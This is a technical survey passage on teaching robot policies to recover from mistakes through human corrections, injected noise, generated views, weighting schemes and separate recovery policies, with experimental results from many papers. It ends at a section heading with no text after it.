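In one task the robot had to pick up a metal beam, drive to a bin and drop the beam in. Wu and colleagues gave each method 20 recorded attempts to learn from. Policies trained on ordinary demonstrations succeeded 58.3% of the time. With corrections, the rate was 75% when the researchers kept updating one policy as the data came in, and 91.7% when they trained a fresh policy on the same data at the end. Some of this gain may have come from the choice of starting positions rather than the corrections, because the operators noticed which positions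 gave the policy trouble and set up more of those.

The second task took place in a toy kitchen, where the robot had to open a cabinet, take out a tomato, put it in a pot and turn the right dial. After 45 recorded attempts, the policy trained on demonstrations alone never finished the whole sequence, while the policy trained with corrections finished it 30% of the time. People operated the robot for only 52% of the steps in the correction data, compared with all of the steps in the demonstrations.

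The benefit varied by task. On an easier picking task without driving, corrections raised success from 66.7% to 77.7%, which is two more successes over 18 test positions. In simulation, where a trained program acted as the expert, corrections helped a great deal with passing an object between two arms. For moving a can, the success rate with 40 attempts' worth of data was 93% with or without corrections.

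DeMaVLA is a much larger system, with 6.6 billion parameters, that folds laundry. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DeMaVLA*, trained it on about 5,000 hours of two-armed robot recordings and then on 37 hours of folding, which included human corrections of its failures. The robot had five minutes to take a crumpled shirt, skirt, towel or pair of trousers from a basket and fold it. It succeeded in 92.5% of 80 trials. π0, an established model that the researchers also trained on folding, succeeded in 76.3%.

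That result shows that human-gated correction can be part of a strong system, but not how much the corrections contributed, because DeMaVLA also differs from π0 in its design and earlier training, and Su and colleagues don't report a version without corrections. The earlier training clearly matters, since with the same final shirt-folding data, success on shirts was 55% after 500 hours of general recordings and 100% after 5,000.

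Both teams suggest tracking how often the operator has to intervene, and treating a falling rate as a sign that there is enough data. The rate takes no extra work to measure, but it also falls when an operator gets bored or starts to trust the robot too much, so it would be wise to confirm the improvement with test runs in which nobody intervenes.

### Signs that corrections are going wrong

Late takeovers are probably the hardest problem to avoid. People usually react after the policy has been going wrong for a while, so the recording starts when the situation is already bad. If the operator always takes over at the edge of the road, the data contains examples of returning from the edge but not of stopping the drift towards it. Likely symptoms are a policy that keeps wandering off and swerving back, and corrections that begin with a sudden, large movement.

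Bi, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Navigation by Imitation in a Pedestrian-Rich Environment*, dealt with this on a small robot car driving around a university campus. Their software always holds the last few steps in memory. When the operator takes over, it saves those steps too, but adjusts the recorded actions according to how far the policy's action was from the operator's. The adjusted actions are guesses, since no expert performed them, but keeping the original actions would be worse because the policy would learn to repeat its own mistake.

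The same operator may also respond differently when a situation recurs, as *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) points out. If one correction steers left around a post and another steers right, a policy that averages them will drive into the post. An easy check is to put an operator in the same recorded situation on two different days and compare what they do. If there are several operators, they should agree beforehand on which way to go.

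Finally, corrections may be relevant only to an old policy. An early Mario-playing policy that keeps getting stuck at one wall will produce many examples of that wall, which a better policy may never touch. Ross and colleagues suspected this had happened in their experiment, where letting the expert take some of the early steps gave a slightly better result. Kelly and colleagues reduced the problem by starting from a cloned policy instead of an untrained one. Collecting corrections in several small rounds, with retraining in between, also helps. If the latest policy's failures look nothing like those corrected in the data, the operator has been correcting mistakes the policy no longer makes.

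### Are the corrections necessary?

Collecting these corrections takes a lot of skilled human time, so it matters whether plain demonstrations could replace them. Theorists have reached seemingly opposite answers.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that the quadratic bound is too pessimistic about cloning. The bound takes ε as given, but longer demonstrations contain more examples. If the same policy is used at every step, the error rate per step can fall in proportion to 1/T for a fixed number of demonstrations. T²ε then grows only in proportion to T, like DAgger's bound. If the total penalty for an attempt also has a fixed ceiling, such as 1 for failure and 0 for success, the number of demonstrations needed doesn't have to depend on the length of the task. They also show that without further assumptions about the policy, there are problems on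 which consulting the expert during training gives no advantage.

The proof assumes that the network can reproduce the expert's behaviour. It also measures error by how well the policy matches the probabilities of the expert's actions, which suits an agent choosing from a limited set of buttons or words. But a gripper's movements are continuous, so a copied movement never exactly matches the original.

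Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) study that case in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. They prove that a cloned policy's error when running can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This holds even if the expert moves smoothly and the physical system settles by itself after a disturbance. When the demonstrations all follow nearly the same path, the clone may react to a small deviation in a way that enlarges it. If each step enlarged a deviation by 10%, a tenth of a millimetre would become about 1.4 metres in 100 steps.

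These results don't contradict each other, because they make different assumptions about actions and error. The second covers only smooth policies that use just the current state and add no elaborate randomness, and it applies only when the expert's demonstrations are too narrow. Corrections are one way to widen them. A language-model agent that picks from a fixed vocabulary is closer to the first case, and a robot arm is closer to the second.

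Carrying out several movements per camera image may help mainly because fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to compound. If so, corrections should reduce that benefit. Zeng and colleagues tested this with HG-DAgger on a simulated arm that screws a leg onto a table. They started with 200 demonstrations and added 40 corrections in each of three rounds. For every failure, they marked the step at which an expert should have stepped in, reset the simulation to that step and recorded the expert from there. This hindsight reduces the problem of late takeovers, but it isn't available on a real robot.

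The expert was a program in two versions. The first chose its movements from information that was also available to the policy, and its corrections shifted the best setting slightly towards looking more often. The second imitated human habits that depend on memory, such as pausing and lining up the leg a set number of times, and its corrections produced no noticeable shift. Compounding errors had a larger effect when the researchers trained on only 100 demonstrations, so corrections may matter most when data is scarce.

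The corrections were still useful in this experiment, which tested how often a policy should look. They fixed missed insertions and failed attempts to screw in the leg, but they didn't fix an arm that kept lining up the leg and never picked it up or inserted it. The expert that gave the corrections kept count of its tries, which the policy couldn't do. Foster, Block and Misra's assumption excludes this situation.

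Before hiring anyone to correct a cloned policy, a builder can learn a lot by watching it fail. If the arm drifts into an unfamiliar position and can't recover, corrections from that position are likely to help. If the arm keeps repeating the same sensible movement in a familiar place, the policy probably needs a longer memory first.

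## Creating mistakes on purpose to get more recovery data

Corrections are easy to collect while a policy fails often. When it fails only once in 50 attempts, and each attempt takes two minutes, an operator has to watch for about 167 hours to see 100 failures. Some failures are also too dangerous to wait for, such as a robot arm swinging into the person beside it. A builder can instead cause mistakes deliberately and record the recoveries.

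As with human takeovers, builders normally train only on the correcting movements, so that the policy doesn't learn to copy the deliberate mistakes.

### Disturbing the expert

*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) adds random noise to an operator's commands during a demonstration. When the operator moves the gripper straight ahead, for example, the noise makes it drift a little to one side, and the operator has to steer it back. The recording pairs each camera image with the operator's command, without the noise. The resulting demonstrations contain many small corrections, collected without ever letting a half-trained policy control the robot.

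Ideally, the disturbed expert strays about as far as the trained policy will, and in the same directions. But the policy doesn't exist until the data does. DART gets around this by training a provisional policy on a few demonstrations and measuring its errors on others:

Σ̂ = average of (π(x) − π\*(x))(π(x) − π\*(x))ᵀ.

Here x is the situation, π(x) is the policy's command and π\*(x) is the expert's. For movement along a single line, Σ̂ is the average squared difference between the two commands. For movement in several directions, Σ̂ is a matrix, so a policy that errs mostly sideways produces mostly sideways noise.

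Suppose a gripper has its fingers on either side of a paper cup, with 10 mm free on each side. On five test steps, the policy's sideways commands differ from the operator's by 4, −6, 5, −3 and 6 mm. The average squared difference is 24.4, so matching noise has a standard deviation of about 5 mm. If the noise and the policy's errors both follow a bell curve, the choice of size works out as follows:

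- With noise of 0.5 mm, nearly every push is smaller than 1.5 mm. The operator's own hand probably varies by more than that, so the recordings contain no new situations.
- With noise of 5 mm, the pushes cover the range of the policy's errors. About 5% of them exceed 10 mm and hit the cup.
- With noise of 30 mm, about 74% of the pushes hit the cup. Practising above the cup would prevent the damage, but 62% of the pushes would still exceed 15 mm, which the policy's own errors do less than 0.3% of the time.

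These errors come from situations on the expert's path, but a policy running alone will stray further as its errors compound. DART therefore lets the builder scale up the noise by a guessed factor.

Laskey and colleagues tried two scaling factors for the noise variance on a Toyota robot that had to push food items aside in a cupboard to reach a mustard bottle. Four people each recorded 10 demonstrations without noise and then 30 more for each method. Without added noise, the cloned policy found the bottle and cleared a path to it 49% of the time. Noise with three times the measured variance raised this to 79%, while six times the variance gave 72%, perhaps because people found that much noise hard to handle.

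DART performed as well as DAgger in four simulated walking and running tasks, with a trained program as the expert. During recording on the most complex task, a humanoid, the noise lowered the expert's score by only 5%, while the policies that DAgger ran scored over 80% below the expert. Noise that the researchers hadn't matched to the policy's errors worked poorly and led to unsafe policies.

DART's theory assumes that the noise doesn't change how the expert behaves. That is true of a program but doubtful for people, since Kelly and colleagues' drivers overcorrected when their steering worked only some of the time. Adding noise only where mistakes are likely can limit the disturbance. *Learning Robust Bed Making using Deep Imitation Learning with DART* (2017) did this by adding noise only to the robot's choice of where to grasp.

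### Adding the noise afterwards

In Policy-Calibrated DAgger (Wang and Kantor, 2026), the expert gives corrections without added noise, as in HG-DAgger. Software then displaces the recorded arm positions and calculates a smooth path from each displaced position back to the expert's movement, generating many corrections from one.

The software uses the policy to set the size of the displacements. Comparing the policy's planned movements with what the expert did next gives Σ̂, which describes the directions in which the policy tends to err. Measuring how far the policy strays is harder, because it can be far from the expert without either being wrong, as when the expert passes an obstacle on the left and the policy passes it on the right.

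Wang and Kantor get around this with a diffusion policy, which produces a movement by starting from random noise and cleaning it up step by step. They add a limited amount of noise to the expert's movement and let the policy clean it up, which gives a blend of the two. Running blends with a growing share of the policy in simulation shows how far the arm settles from the expert's path. Extrapolating to the policy alone gives a distance W, and the noise is

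Σ = (‖W‖² / tr Σ̂) Σ̂,

where tr Σ̂ is the sum of the variances in all directions. Σ̂ determines the shape of the noise and W its overall size.

They compared this with fixed noise sizes on a simulated flat three-link arm that had to reach a target among obstacles. Cloning alone succeeded 68.0% of the time. The table shows success rates after one and five rounds of corrections, with noise measured in multiples of the arm's typical movement per step.

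| Noise added to the corrections | Success after round 1 | Success after round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (HG-DAgger) | 79.9% | 87.3% |
| 2 | 81.9% | 89.1% |
| 4 | 82.7% | 89.2% |
| 8 | 83.9% | 87.1% |
| 16 | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Set from the policy | 82.0% | 89.3% |

Large noise helped the crude early policy, but by round 5 the largest size did worse than no noise. A builder who tunes the noise once and keeps that setting will probably end up with too much. Averaged over the five rounds, noise set from the policy beat no noise by a modest 2.8 points and did about as well as the best fixed size. Its main advantage is that builders don't have to try out different sizes.

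The method assumes that a simple controller can return a displaced arm to the recorded path. All the tests were in simulation and used a planning program as the expert. In a more realistic simulation of an arm reaching for an engine lever, the success rate after two rounds was 63.4% with the noise and 58.1% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. In that simulation, the software displaced the arm's recorded position but reused the original camera image, although a displaced camera would have seen something different.

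### Generating the missing camera views

Diffusion Meets DAgger, the 2024 method behind the cup-stacking result, generates the missing image. Zhang and colleagues adapted an image generator to recordings from a camera on the robot's wrist. The generator takes a real image and a shift, typically 2 to 4 cm in a random direction, and produces the view from the shifted position.

Each new image needs a movement as its label, and the movement to the camera's next recorded position can be wrong. Suppose the expert moves 1 cm towards the cup per frame and the camera is shifted 2 cm forward. The next recorded position is then 1 cm behind the shifted camera, so the label would be a movement away from the cup. Zhang and colleagues instead use the movement to the position three frames later, which is 1 cm ahead of the shifted camera.

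With only eight demonstrations of pushing an apple to a target, the method succeeded in 80% of ten trials, compared with 20% for cloning. With 1,447 demonstrations of placing a cup on a saucer, it still raised success with unfamiliar cups from 16% to 64% over 25 trials.

The method assumes that the robot can recover from every imagined position by moving, but this assumption fails if the robot has tipped a cup in the wrong place and spilled coffee beans. The method also generates single images, so it is poor at showing how soft objects respond to the gripper.

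A newer approach uses a world model, a network that predicts video from planned movements. *WM-DAgger* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generates video of the arm leaving the expert's path and coming back, then trains the policy only on the return. With 20 demonstrations of pushing a soft bag into a basket, the policy succeeded in 96.7% of 30 runs, compared with 56.7% for Diffusion Meets DAgger and 30.0% for cloning. Folding a towel was harder, with success rates of 46.7%, 10% and 0% in the same order.

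Two safeguards account for much of that result. The software allows only detours that point mostly backwards along the expert's path, so the return also makes progress on the task. Without this rule, the arm moved erratically and never succeeded. The software also discards videos whose last frame doesn't look enough like the real image from the same position. Without this filter, success fell substantially, to 66.7% in the paper's table or 46.7% in its text.

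Larger robot models are now trained partly on such imagined recoveries. In *XPACE* (2026), they make up 8% of the data mixture in one training stage. Each clip is real video except for the detour and return, which are synthetic.

### Multiplying a few human corrections

Hoque, Mandlekar and colleagues (2024), in *IntervenGen*, start from real corrections and vary them in simulation:

1. A person corrects the policy's mistakes in ten attempts.
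2. Software sets up a new scene with the objects in different places and runs the policy until it makes a mistake.
3. The software picks one of the human corrections, shifts and turns it to fit the object's new position, and replays it.
4. If the robot then completes the task, the software keeps the correcting part.
5. After collecting 1,000 such corrections, the researchers train a new policy on them and the original demonstrations.

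The mistakes in these tests came from giving the robot a wrong estimate of an object's position. In a task where the robot put a pod into a coffee machine, the original policy succeeded 2% of the time. Adding the ten human corrections raised this to 10%, and adding the 1,000 generated ones raised it to 80%. When the researchers varied the scenes but reused the ten original mistakes, success was only 42%. Much of the benefit therefore came from letting the policy make new mistakes.

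A generated correction helps less than a human one. On an assembly task, 100 generated corrections gave 24% success and 100 human corrections gave 46%. But 1,000 corrections generated from ten human ones gave 70%. Collecting those ten took 3.6 minutes, compared with 29.9 minutes for the 100 human corrections.

IntervenGen works with rigid objects whose positions the software knows while it generates data. The robot must also be able to sense something that reveals its error. In the coffee task and several others, the researchers gave the robot the object's true position once it made contact, as a substitute for touch.

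By late 2026, a language model could take over the human's part. In *RoboCoEvo* (Qi, Xiao et al., 2026), GPT-6 Astra sorts a policy's failures by cause and writes two programs for each kind, one to detect it and one to recover from it. A simulator runs the recovery program from recorded failures and altered copies of them, and the system keeps the successful recoveries. On RoboTwin, a set of 50 simulated two-armed tasks, the policy's success rate rose from 79% to 93% in two rounds. The share of targeted failures from which the policy recovered by itself rose from 18% to 54%, so it hadn't only learned to avoid them.

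More recovery data can also make a policy worse. On a task of picking up trash, the original policy met 63% of the goals on average. When the language model devised a separate recovery for every failure, similar failures got different solutions, and the retrained policy met only 27%. It met 76% when each kind of failure had one shared program, and 84% when the altered copies were added. The programs also become outdated as the policy improves. Detectors that recognized at least 94% of the original policy's failures recognized only 54% to 72% of the improved policy's, depending on the benchmark.

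### Staging a failure by hand

The simplest method is to stage mistakes by hand, without a simulator or image generator. For example, an operator lays a cup on its side, starts recording and steers the robot arm to set the cup upright. The recording ends when the normal task can resume, and the operator repeats this with the cup in other positions. *EgoRecovery* (2026) stages situations such as a brush that has failed to go into a tube and a partly finished sweep.

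Staging mistakes is slow, but the physics is real and the operator can disrupt the scene in ways that adding noise to the arm's movements rarely would. *FLARE* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method for each type of failure. For failures where only the arm is out of place, software creates the error by moving the arm at random, then calculates the way back. For failures where an object has toppled or jammed, *FLARE* collects 10 to 20 human demonstrations of putting it right, starting from failures that the policy produced in simulation.

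Operators may stage the failures they think of rather than those the policy produces. To avoid this, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, run the policy 100 times, record how far the gripper or object was out of place at each failed stage, and draw new errors from the same range. On real robots, people then steer the arms out of those states. Average success on real tasks was 15.9 points higher than for policies given the same number of extra recordings of normal work. CARE also adds a monitor that tells the policy when to correct itself, so the gain can't be attributed to the recordings alone.

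Simulation reduces the need to create failures on purpose. *FailPoint-X* (2026) ran a policy undisturbed, saved the states in which it failed, and restored them exactly for a person to take over. In *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), operators also start from recorded failures.

### Mistakes that are hard to manufacture

All these methods handle small deviations well, because finding the way back is mostly a geometric problem. They can also stop a policy from relying on misleading cues. In ordinary demonstrations, an arm above the saucer is always holding the cup, so a policy that has missed the cup may still go on to make the placing motion. Zhao and colleagues argue that showing the arm in many positions at each stage teaches the policy to check the cup instead of the arm's position.

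An arm can make an error of understanding even when its movements are perfectly accurate, for example by taking the red cup when it should fetch the blue one. Adding noise around the path to the blue cup is unlikely to produce this error. An operator could stage it by starting with the red cup in the gripper and recording how to put it back. But a policy that confuses the two cups before grasping will probably still confuse them afterwards. It needs training in telling the cups apart so that it can detect when this recovery applies.

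Recovery is even harder to teach when the robot can't sense its mistake. In another IntervenGen test, the handle of a metal nut could be on either side, and the robot's observations didn't show which. A policy trained on successful demonstrations of both versions succeeded 62% of the time, not much better than guessing. With generated recoveries it succeeded 90% of the time, because the robot could sense that its gripper had closed fully after a missed grasp. A robot without a force sensor can't detect a loose screw that looks tight, and more recovery data wouldn't help. The robot needs another sensor or a way to test the screw.

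IntervenGen and RoboCoEvo keep only recoveries that succeed, so their data contains no examples of giving up. If a cup has smashed, the right response may be to move the arm clear and call somebody. A builder who wants that behaviour has to stage such failures separately, with broken cups and recordings that end in a safe stop.

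## Training robots on recovery data

A recording of a human takeover includes the robot's actions before the correction, both good and bad. Suppose an arm carries a cup well for ten seconds, then drifts left for two seconds before the operator takes over and steers it back. Behaviour cloning on the whole recording would teach the arm to drift as well as to return. HG-DAgger avoids this by keeping only the operator's movements, but it also discards the ten seconds of good carrying.

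### Choosing what to copy

Discarding the robot's own movements can lead to new mistakes. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) points out that a policy trained without those movements may behave quite differently in the next round. If it now approaches the saucer from the right, corrections for drifting left won't help much.

Their method, intervention-weighted regression, keeps the robot's movements but gives the corrections extra weight. Training minimizes

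average of ‖π(s_I) − a_I‖² + average of ‖π(s_R) − a_R‖²,

where s_I and a_I are a situation and movement from a correction, and s_R and a_R come from the rest of the data. Each average counts once, so a small set of corrections matters as much as everything else combined. The researchers reason that people tend to take over where precision matters, such as when a pod has to go into a coffee machine, so these movements deserve the most practice.

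In simulation, three operators corrected a coffee-making policy that started with a 52.0% success rate. HG-DAgger raised this to 69.6% on average, and intervention-weighted regression raised it to 87.5%. In a second task, threading a rod through a ring, HG-DAgger reached 75.3% and intervention-weighted regression reached 87.3%. Keeping the robot's own movements in the training data without giving the corrections extra weight gave only 74.7%, so both parts of the method matter. Intervention-weighted regression did about as well on recordings collected with HG-DAgger as on its own, so the gain came mainly from how it used the data. These policies received the exact positions of the objects, which a real robot would have to work out from camera images.

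Intervention-weighted regression still copies the two seconds of drift. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, remove them in a system called Sirius. They found that their operator took about two seconds to react to a mistake, or 15 robot actions, so they give the last 15 actions before each takeover a weight of zero. Corrections make up half of the total weight, demonstrations keep their natural share, and the robot's other movements get what remains. If P(c) is the share of the data that belongs to type c, and P\*(c) is the share it should have in training, each step of that type gets the weight

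w = P\*(c) / P(c).

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 steps and 30 takeovers. The table shows how much of the training each method would devote to each part.

| Part of the data | Steps | Copy everything | HG-DAgger | Intervention-weighted regression | Sirius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 2,700 | 27% | 73% | 15% | 27% |
| Robot working normally | 5,850 | 58.5% | 0% | 32.5% | 23% |
| Last 15 actions before each takeover | 450 | 4.5% | 0% | 2.5% | 0% |
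| Corrections | 1,000 | 10% | 27% | 50% | 50% |

In Sirius, each correcting step would have a weight of 5, and each step of normal robot work a weight of about 0.39.

Liu and Nasiriany's team removed the weights one at a time on two simulated tasks. Success fell each time, including when they removed the zero weight on the actions before a takeover. It also fell when corrections made up much more or much less than half of the training, perhaps because too many corrections leave too little variety. Cloning the same data without weights performed poorly, which the team attributes to the policy copying bad behaviour. This is fairly direct evidence that copying whole recordings teaches mistakes.

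They also tried limiting the dataset to 500 recordings. When they deleted the recordings with the fewest interventions first, the results were at least as good as with the full dataset, even on a task with more than 3,000 recordings, and training converged twice as fast.

The two-second window suits one operator, since only one person worked on each task. With a slower operator, part of the mistake would stay in the training data, while a faster one would cause Sirius to discard some good movements. A builder can estimate the right window by watching some takeovers and noting how long before each one the trouble began.

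### Labelling movements as better or worse than expected

A fixed window labels every robot action just before a takeover as bad and every other robot action as acceptable. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, uses a finer-grained method called RECAP to train π\*0.6, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In the *π\*0.6* paper, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe RECAP as reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error according to a numerical reward.

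People first mark each attempt as a success or a failure. A second network, the value function V, then learns to predict the remaining cost from any point in an attempt. Each step costs 1 and a failure costs a large additional amount, so V = −400 means roughly that the robot should finish in 400 more steps. The advantage of the robot's actions over the next N steps is

A = −N + V(later) − V(now).

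Suppose V is −400 now and −320 after 50 steps. The advantage is −50 − 320 + 400 = 30, which means the robot got 30 steps further than expected. If the robot instead tips the cup over and V falls to −600, the advantage is −250.

The software compares the advantage with a threshold for the task and adds "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the policy's input. The policy learns which movements go with each label. When the robot is working, the software always supplies the positive label. The policy can therefore train on whole recordings, including mistakes, with much less risk of repeating them. Human corrections always get the positive label, whatever V predicts. This is reasonable only if operators correct well, because the policy would learn a clumsy takeover as an example of good work.

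Amin and colleagues compared their method, RECAP, with two established ways of using the same value function for folding T-shirts and shorts. All three used the same robot data. With advantage-weighted regression, which gives better actions more weight, the robot succeeded reasonably often but worked slowly. With PPO, which adjusts the policy directly towards higher reward, it also folded far fewer items per hour than with RECAP.

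Adding data from the robot's own attempts more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on espresso making and on folding varied laundry. The final policies learned from unaided attempts and corrections together, so these results don't show how much the corrections contributed. Amin and colleagues say corrections mainly fix large mistakes. Operators disrupt the robot's work when they take over, and they can't correct with consistent quality or do much about the robot's general speed.

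Another test used the method without corrections. The researchers repeatedly laid out a shirt in a way that often led the robot to fold it wrongly, and counted an attempt as successful only if the collar ended up centred and facing upwards. After two rounds of 600 unaided attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

Sirius reports less encouraging results for learned values. A reinforcement-learning method did worse than the paper's simple weights on the same data. Every recording in that data ended in success because the operator always stepped in, and the paper suggests this made it hard to learn which states were good. A builder who wants to use a value function should probably keep some failed attempts.

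### Moving back before trying again

Operators who take over usually push the task forward from wherever the robot has ended up. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead ask them to return the robot to a familiar position before correcting the mistake. For example, if a robot misses the collar while putting a shirt on a hanger, the operator first moves the hanger back to a position that is common in the ordinary demonstrations, then inserts it properly. The recording ends there, even if the robot still has to hang the shirt on the rail. To help the operator, the software marks the areas on the camera image where the grippers spent the most time during the demonstrations.

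Moving back undoes progress, so an expert whose only aim was to finish quickly wouldn't do it. But it should be easier to learn than inserting the hanger from an awkward angle, because many positions above the shirt are good enough for a new attempt. It also lets the robot try several times. If each attempt has a 60% chance of success and the robot can always get back, the chance of succeeding within three attempts is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. This assumes the attempts are independent, but a policy that misjudges the position of the collar may miss in the same way each time.

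After training on five hours of data, the robot completed the whole shirt-hanging task in 78.3% of 60 trials. Hu and colleagues compare this with two earlier systems on similar tasks, one that reached 75% with about 89 hours of demonstrations and one that reached about 64% with 116 hours. Those systems used different robots and policies, so the researchers' own comparison on the same robot is a safer basis for planning. In that comparison, their method needed at most half as much data as ordinary demonstrations.

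Their method also did better than HG-DAgger. In a simulated assembly task, operators who weren't told to move back recorded three to ten times as many frames of pushing forward as of moving back. With the instruction, the ratio was between one and two. Ending the recording after the correction helped as well. Hu and colleagues suspect that a policy continuing from a scene a person has just fixed produces data about situations it wouldn't reach alone.

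The method uses ordinary behaviour cloning and drops the robot's own movements from any attempt that needed a takeover. A builder can therefore adopt it by changing only the instructions to operators, so it is an easy improvement to try first.

### A second policy for getting back

All of these methods train one policy both to do the task and to recover. Another option is to train a separate policy just for getting back to a safe state. This policy can also help prevent trouble, because it can estimate whether getting back will be possible.

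Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, wanted robots to practise without a person resetting the scene after every attempt. They train a forward policy to do the task and a reset policy to return to the starting state. Along with the reset policy, the software learns Q_reset(s, a), an estimate of how well a reset would go after action a in state s. If the reward is 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, this is the probability of success. The robot may carry out an action only if

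Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min.

If the robot seems unlikely to be able to return after an action, the reset policy takes over before the robot acts. This is a learned, approximate version of the reachability test for irreversible actions. As the reset policy improves, it can return the robot from more places, so the forward policy can explore more widely.

In a small grid world, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without slowing learning. In a simulated puck-pushing task, the method earned the same reward as ordinary training with half as many manual resets, though it learned somewhat more slowly. In another simulation, where a running robot could fall off a cliff, the method needed about a tenth of the resets and ended with a higher reward, probably because the robot wasted less time at the bottom of the cliff.

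The estimate can be wrong in unfamiliar states, so Eysenbach and colleagues train several versions of it. A builder can stop the robot when any version is too low, or accept more risk by waiting until all of them are. The larger limitation is the goal of returning to the start. A strict reset policy would rule out breaking eggs for an omelette, because eggs can't be unbroken.

Recovery RL asks for less. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train a recovery policy to reach a nearby state from which danger is unlikely, without returning to the start. The builder defines what counts as a violation, such as tipping over a carton of milk, and supplies some recorded examples. From these the software learns a risk estimate:

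Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q_risk(s′, a′)].

Here c is 1 if the current state is already a violation and 0 if not, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ gives less weight to violations further in the future. If the task policy proposes an action whose risk is above a threshold ε, the recovery policy chooses the action instead.

Suppose γ is 0.9, ε is 0.3 and the robot is certain to hit a wall unless its actions change. At 12 steps from the wall the risk is 0.9¹², or 0.28, so the task policy stays in control. At 11 steps it is 0.31, and the recovery policy takes over. If the robot needs 15 steps to stop, that is too late, so a builder has to choose γ and ε to suit the robot's stopping distance.

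Designers must decide what the task policy should learn from a takeover. Suppose the task policy proposes moving forward and the recovery policy moves the robot back. If the training data records only the backward movement, the task policy learns nothing about its own proposal and may keep making it. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore record the proposed action together with what happened next, so the task policy learns that trying to go forward here results in moving backward. This works in reinforcement learning, which learns from consequences, but it would be dangerous in behaviour cloning because the policy would copy the unsafe proposal.

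The Recovery RL paper compares its method with five others that train one policy for both safety and the task. Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times better than that of the next best method in simulation, and three times better on a real surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles. However, the method depends on examples of what can go wrong, so its risk estimate is unlikely to flag a danger that resembles nothing in its data.

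### Recova

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Recova*, published in October 2026, apply the two-policy idea to failures that have already happened. Their system works as follows:

1. A language model that writes and runs code builds a simulated copy of the robot's workstation. It attempts the task there and develops a fix for each kind of failure. Successful attempts train a task policy, and successful fixes train a recovery policy.
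2. On the real robot, the task policy works while Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model that can interpret images, checks the cameras every ten seconds.
3. If the scene needs fixing, Gemini names a recovery, such as "push the stuck ring down". If the recovery policy has learned it, it gets up to 50 seconds to carry it out.
4. Gemini checks whether the task can resume. If it can, the arms return to their home position and the task policy starts a new attempt. If not, a person demonstrates the recovery.
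5. After each round, successful attempts and human demonstrations of the task go to the task policy. Verified recoveries and human demonstrations of recovery go to the recovery policy. The failed parts stay in a log and out of the training data.

Sometimes the robot stalls but nothing in the scene needs fixing, so a person demonstrates the task itself rather than a recovery.

The researchers tested three versions on real two-armed robots, with 20 trials per task. The first was the base policy before any DAgger rounds on the real robot, the second was the policy after those rounds, and the third could also use the recovery skills.

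| Task | Base policy | After DAgger fine-tuning | With recovery skills switched on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pack a pencil box | 20% | 70% | 85% |
| Stack rings | 35% | 75% | 90% |
| Draw a mahjong tile | 25% | 85% | 90% |
| Discard a mahjong tile | 15% | 80% | 85% |
| Mean | 23.8% | 77.5% | 87.5% |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning the task policy, which raised the total from 19 successes in 80 trials to 62. The recovery skills added eight more, but only one in 20 trials on each mahjong task. If the skills made no difference, a gap of eight or more in either direction would arise by chance about one time in ten. The gain is plausible, especially as all four tasks improved, but confirming it would take more trials. None of the three versions just returned the arms to their starting position and tried again, so part of the gain may also come from having another attempt.

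The fall in human takeovers is even less certain. Liu and colleagues tracked takeovers over four rounds of drawing a mahjong tile. A person took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth, while the task policy went from completing one of eight episodes to six of seven. But even if the true takeover rate were 35%, seven episodes would include no takeovers about 5% of the time. In a later 14-minute session with four robots, people were in control for 11% of the time. The system still needed an operator, but it is useful that one person could supervise four robots.

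On two sets of simulated tasks, the system used recovery programs instead of a learned recovery policy. It succeeded 78.8% and 64.9% of the time, compared with 71.7% and 38.0% for the best earlier systems. The earlier figures come from other publications, so differences in the underlying policies may explain part of the gap.

Recova is also slow to detect problems. Gemini typically takes 4.5 seconds to respond after each ten-second interval, and the task policy keeps moving in the meantime. This delay is acceptable for a ring stuck on a peg, which will stay there, but too long to catch a falling cup. Leave No Trace and Recovery RL check each action before the robot carries it out, so they can prevent some accidents that Recova could only recover from afterward.

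### One policy or two

A single policy can correct a small slip immediately, without another program having to detect it. It also avoids a hand-over in which a separate recovery policy might leave the cup somewhere the task policy can't handle. RaC shows that one policy can learn both to do a task and to move back when an attempt goes wrong.

Separate task and recovery policies make more sense when their goals conflict. A task policy benefits from moving quickly and trying new things, while a recovery policy may need to give up progress. The same camera image can also call for different movements. An arm holding the red cup should place it if somebody asked for the red cup and put it back if they asked for the blue one. Recova gives its recovery policy an explicit instruction, which removes some of this ambiguity and lets the policy use the same skill in other tasks. Builders can also improve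 or test a separate recovery policy without retraining the task policy.

But two policies need a reliable switch between them. A false alarm interrupts a robot that is doing the task correctly, and if a failure is missed, the recovery policy doesn't start when it is needed. The switch can also become outdated, as RoboCoEvo's failure detectors did when its policy improved.

The evidence doesn't settle whether to use one policy or two. Recovery RL did better than the single-policy methods it was compared with, but it was tested in reinforcement learning, where a policy explores by trying actions that may be dangerous. Recova's real-robot tests don't include a comparison with one policy trained on both of its datasets. A reasonable starting point is to train one policy to handle frequent, minor slips and add a second for rare or serious failures, especially those that should end in a safe stop.

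### The worry about carelessness

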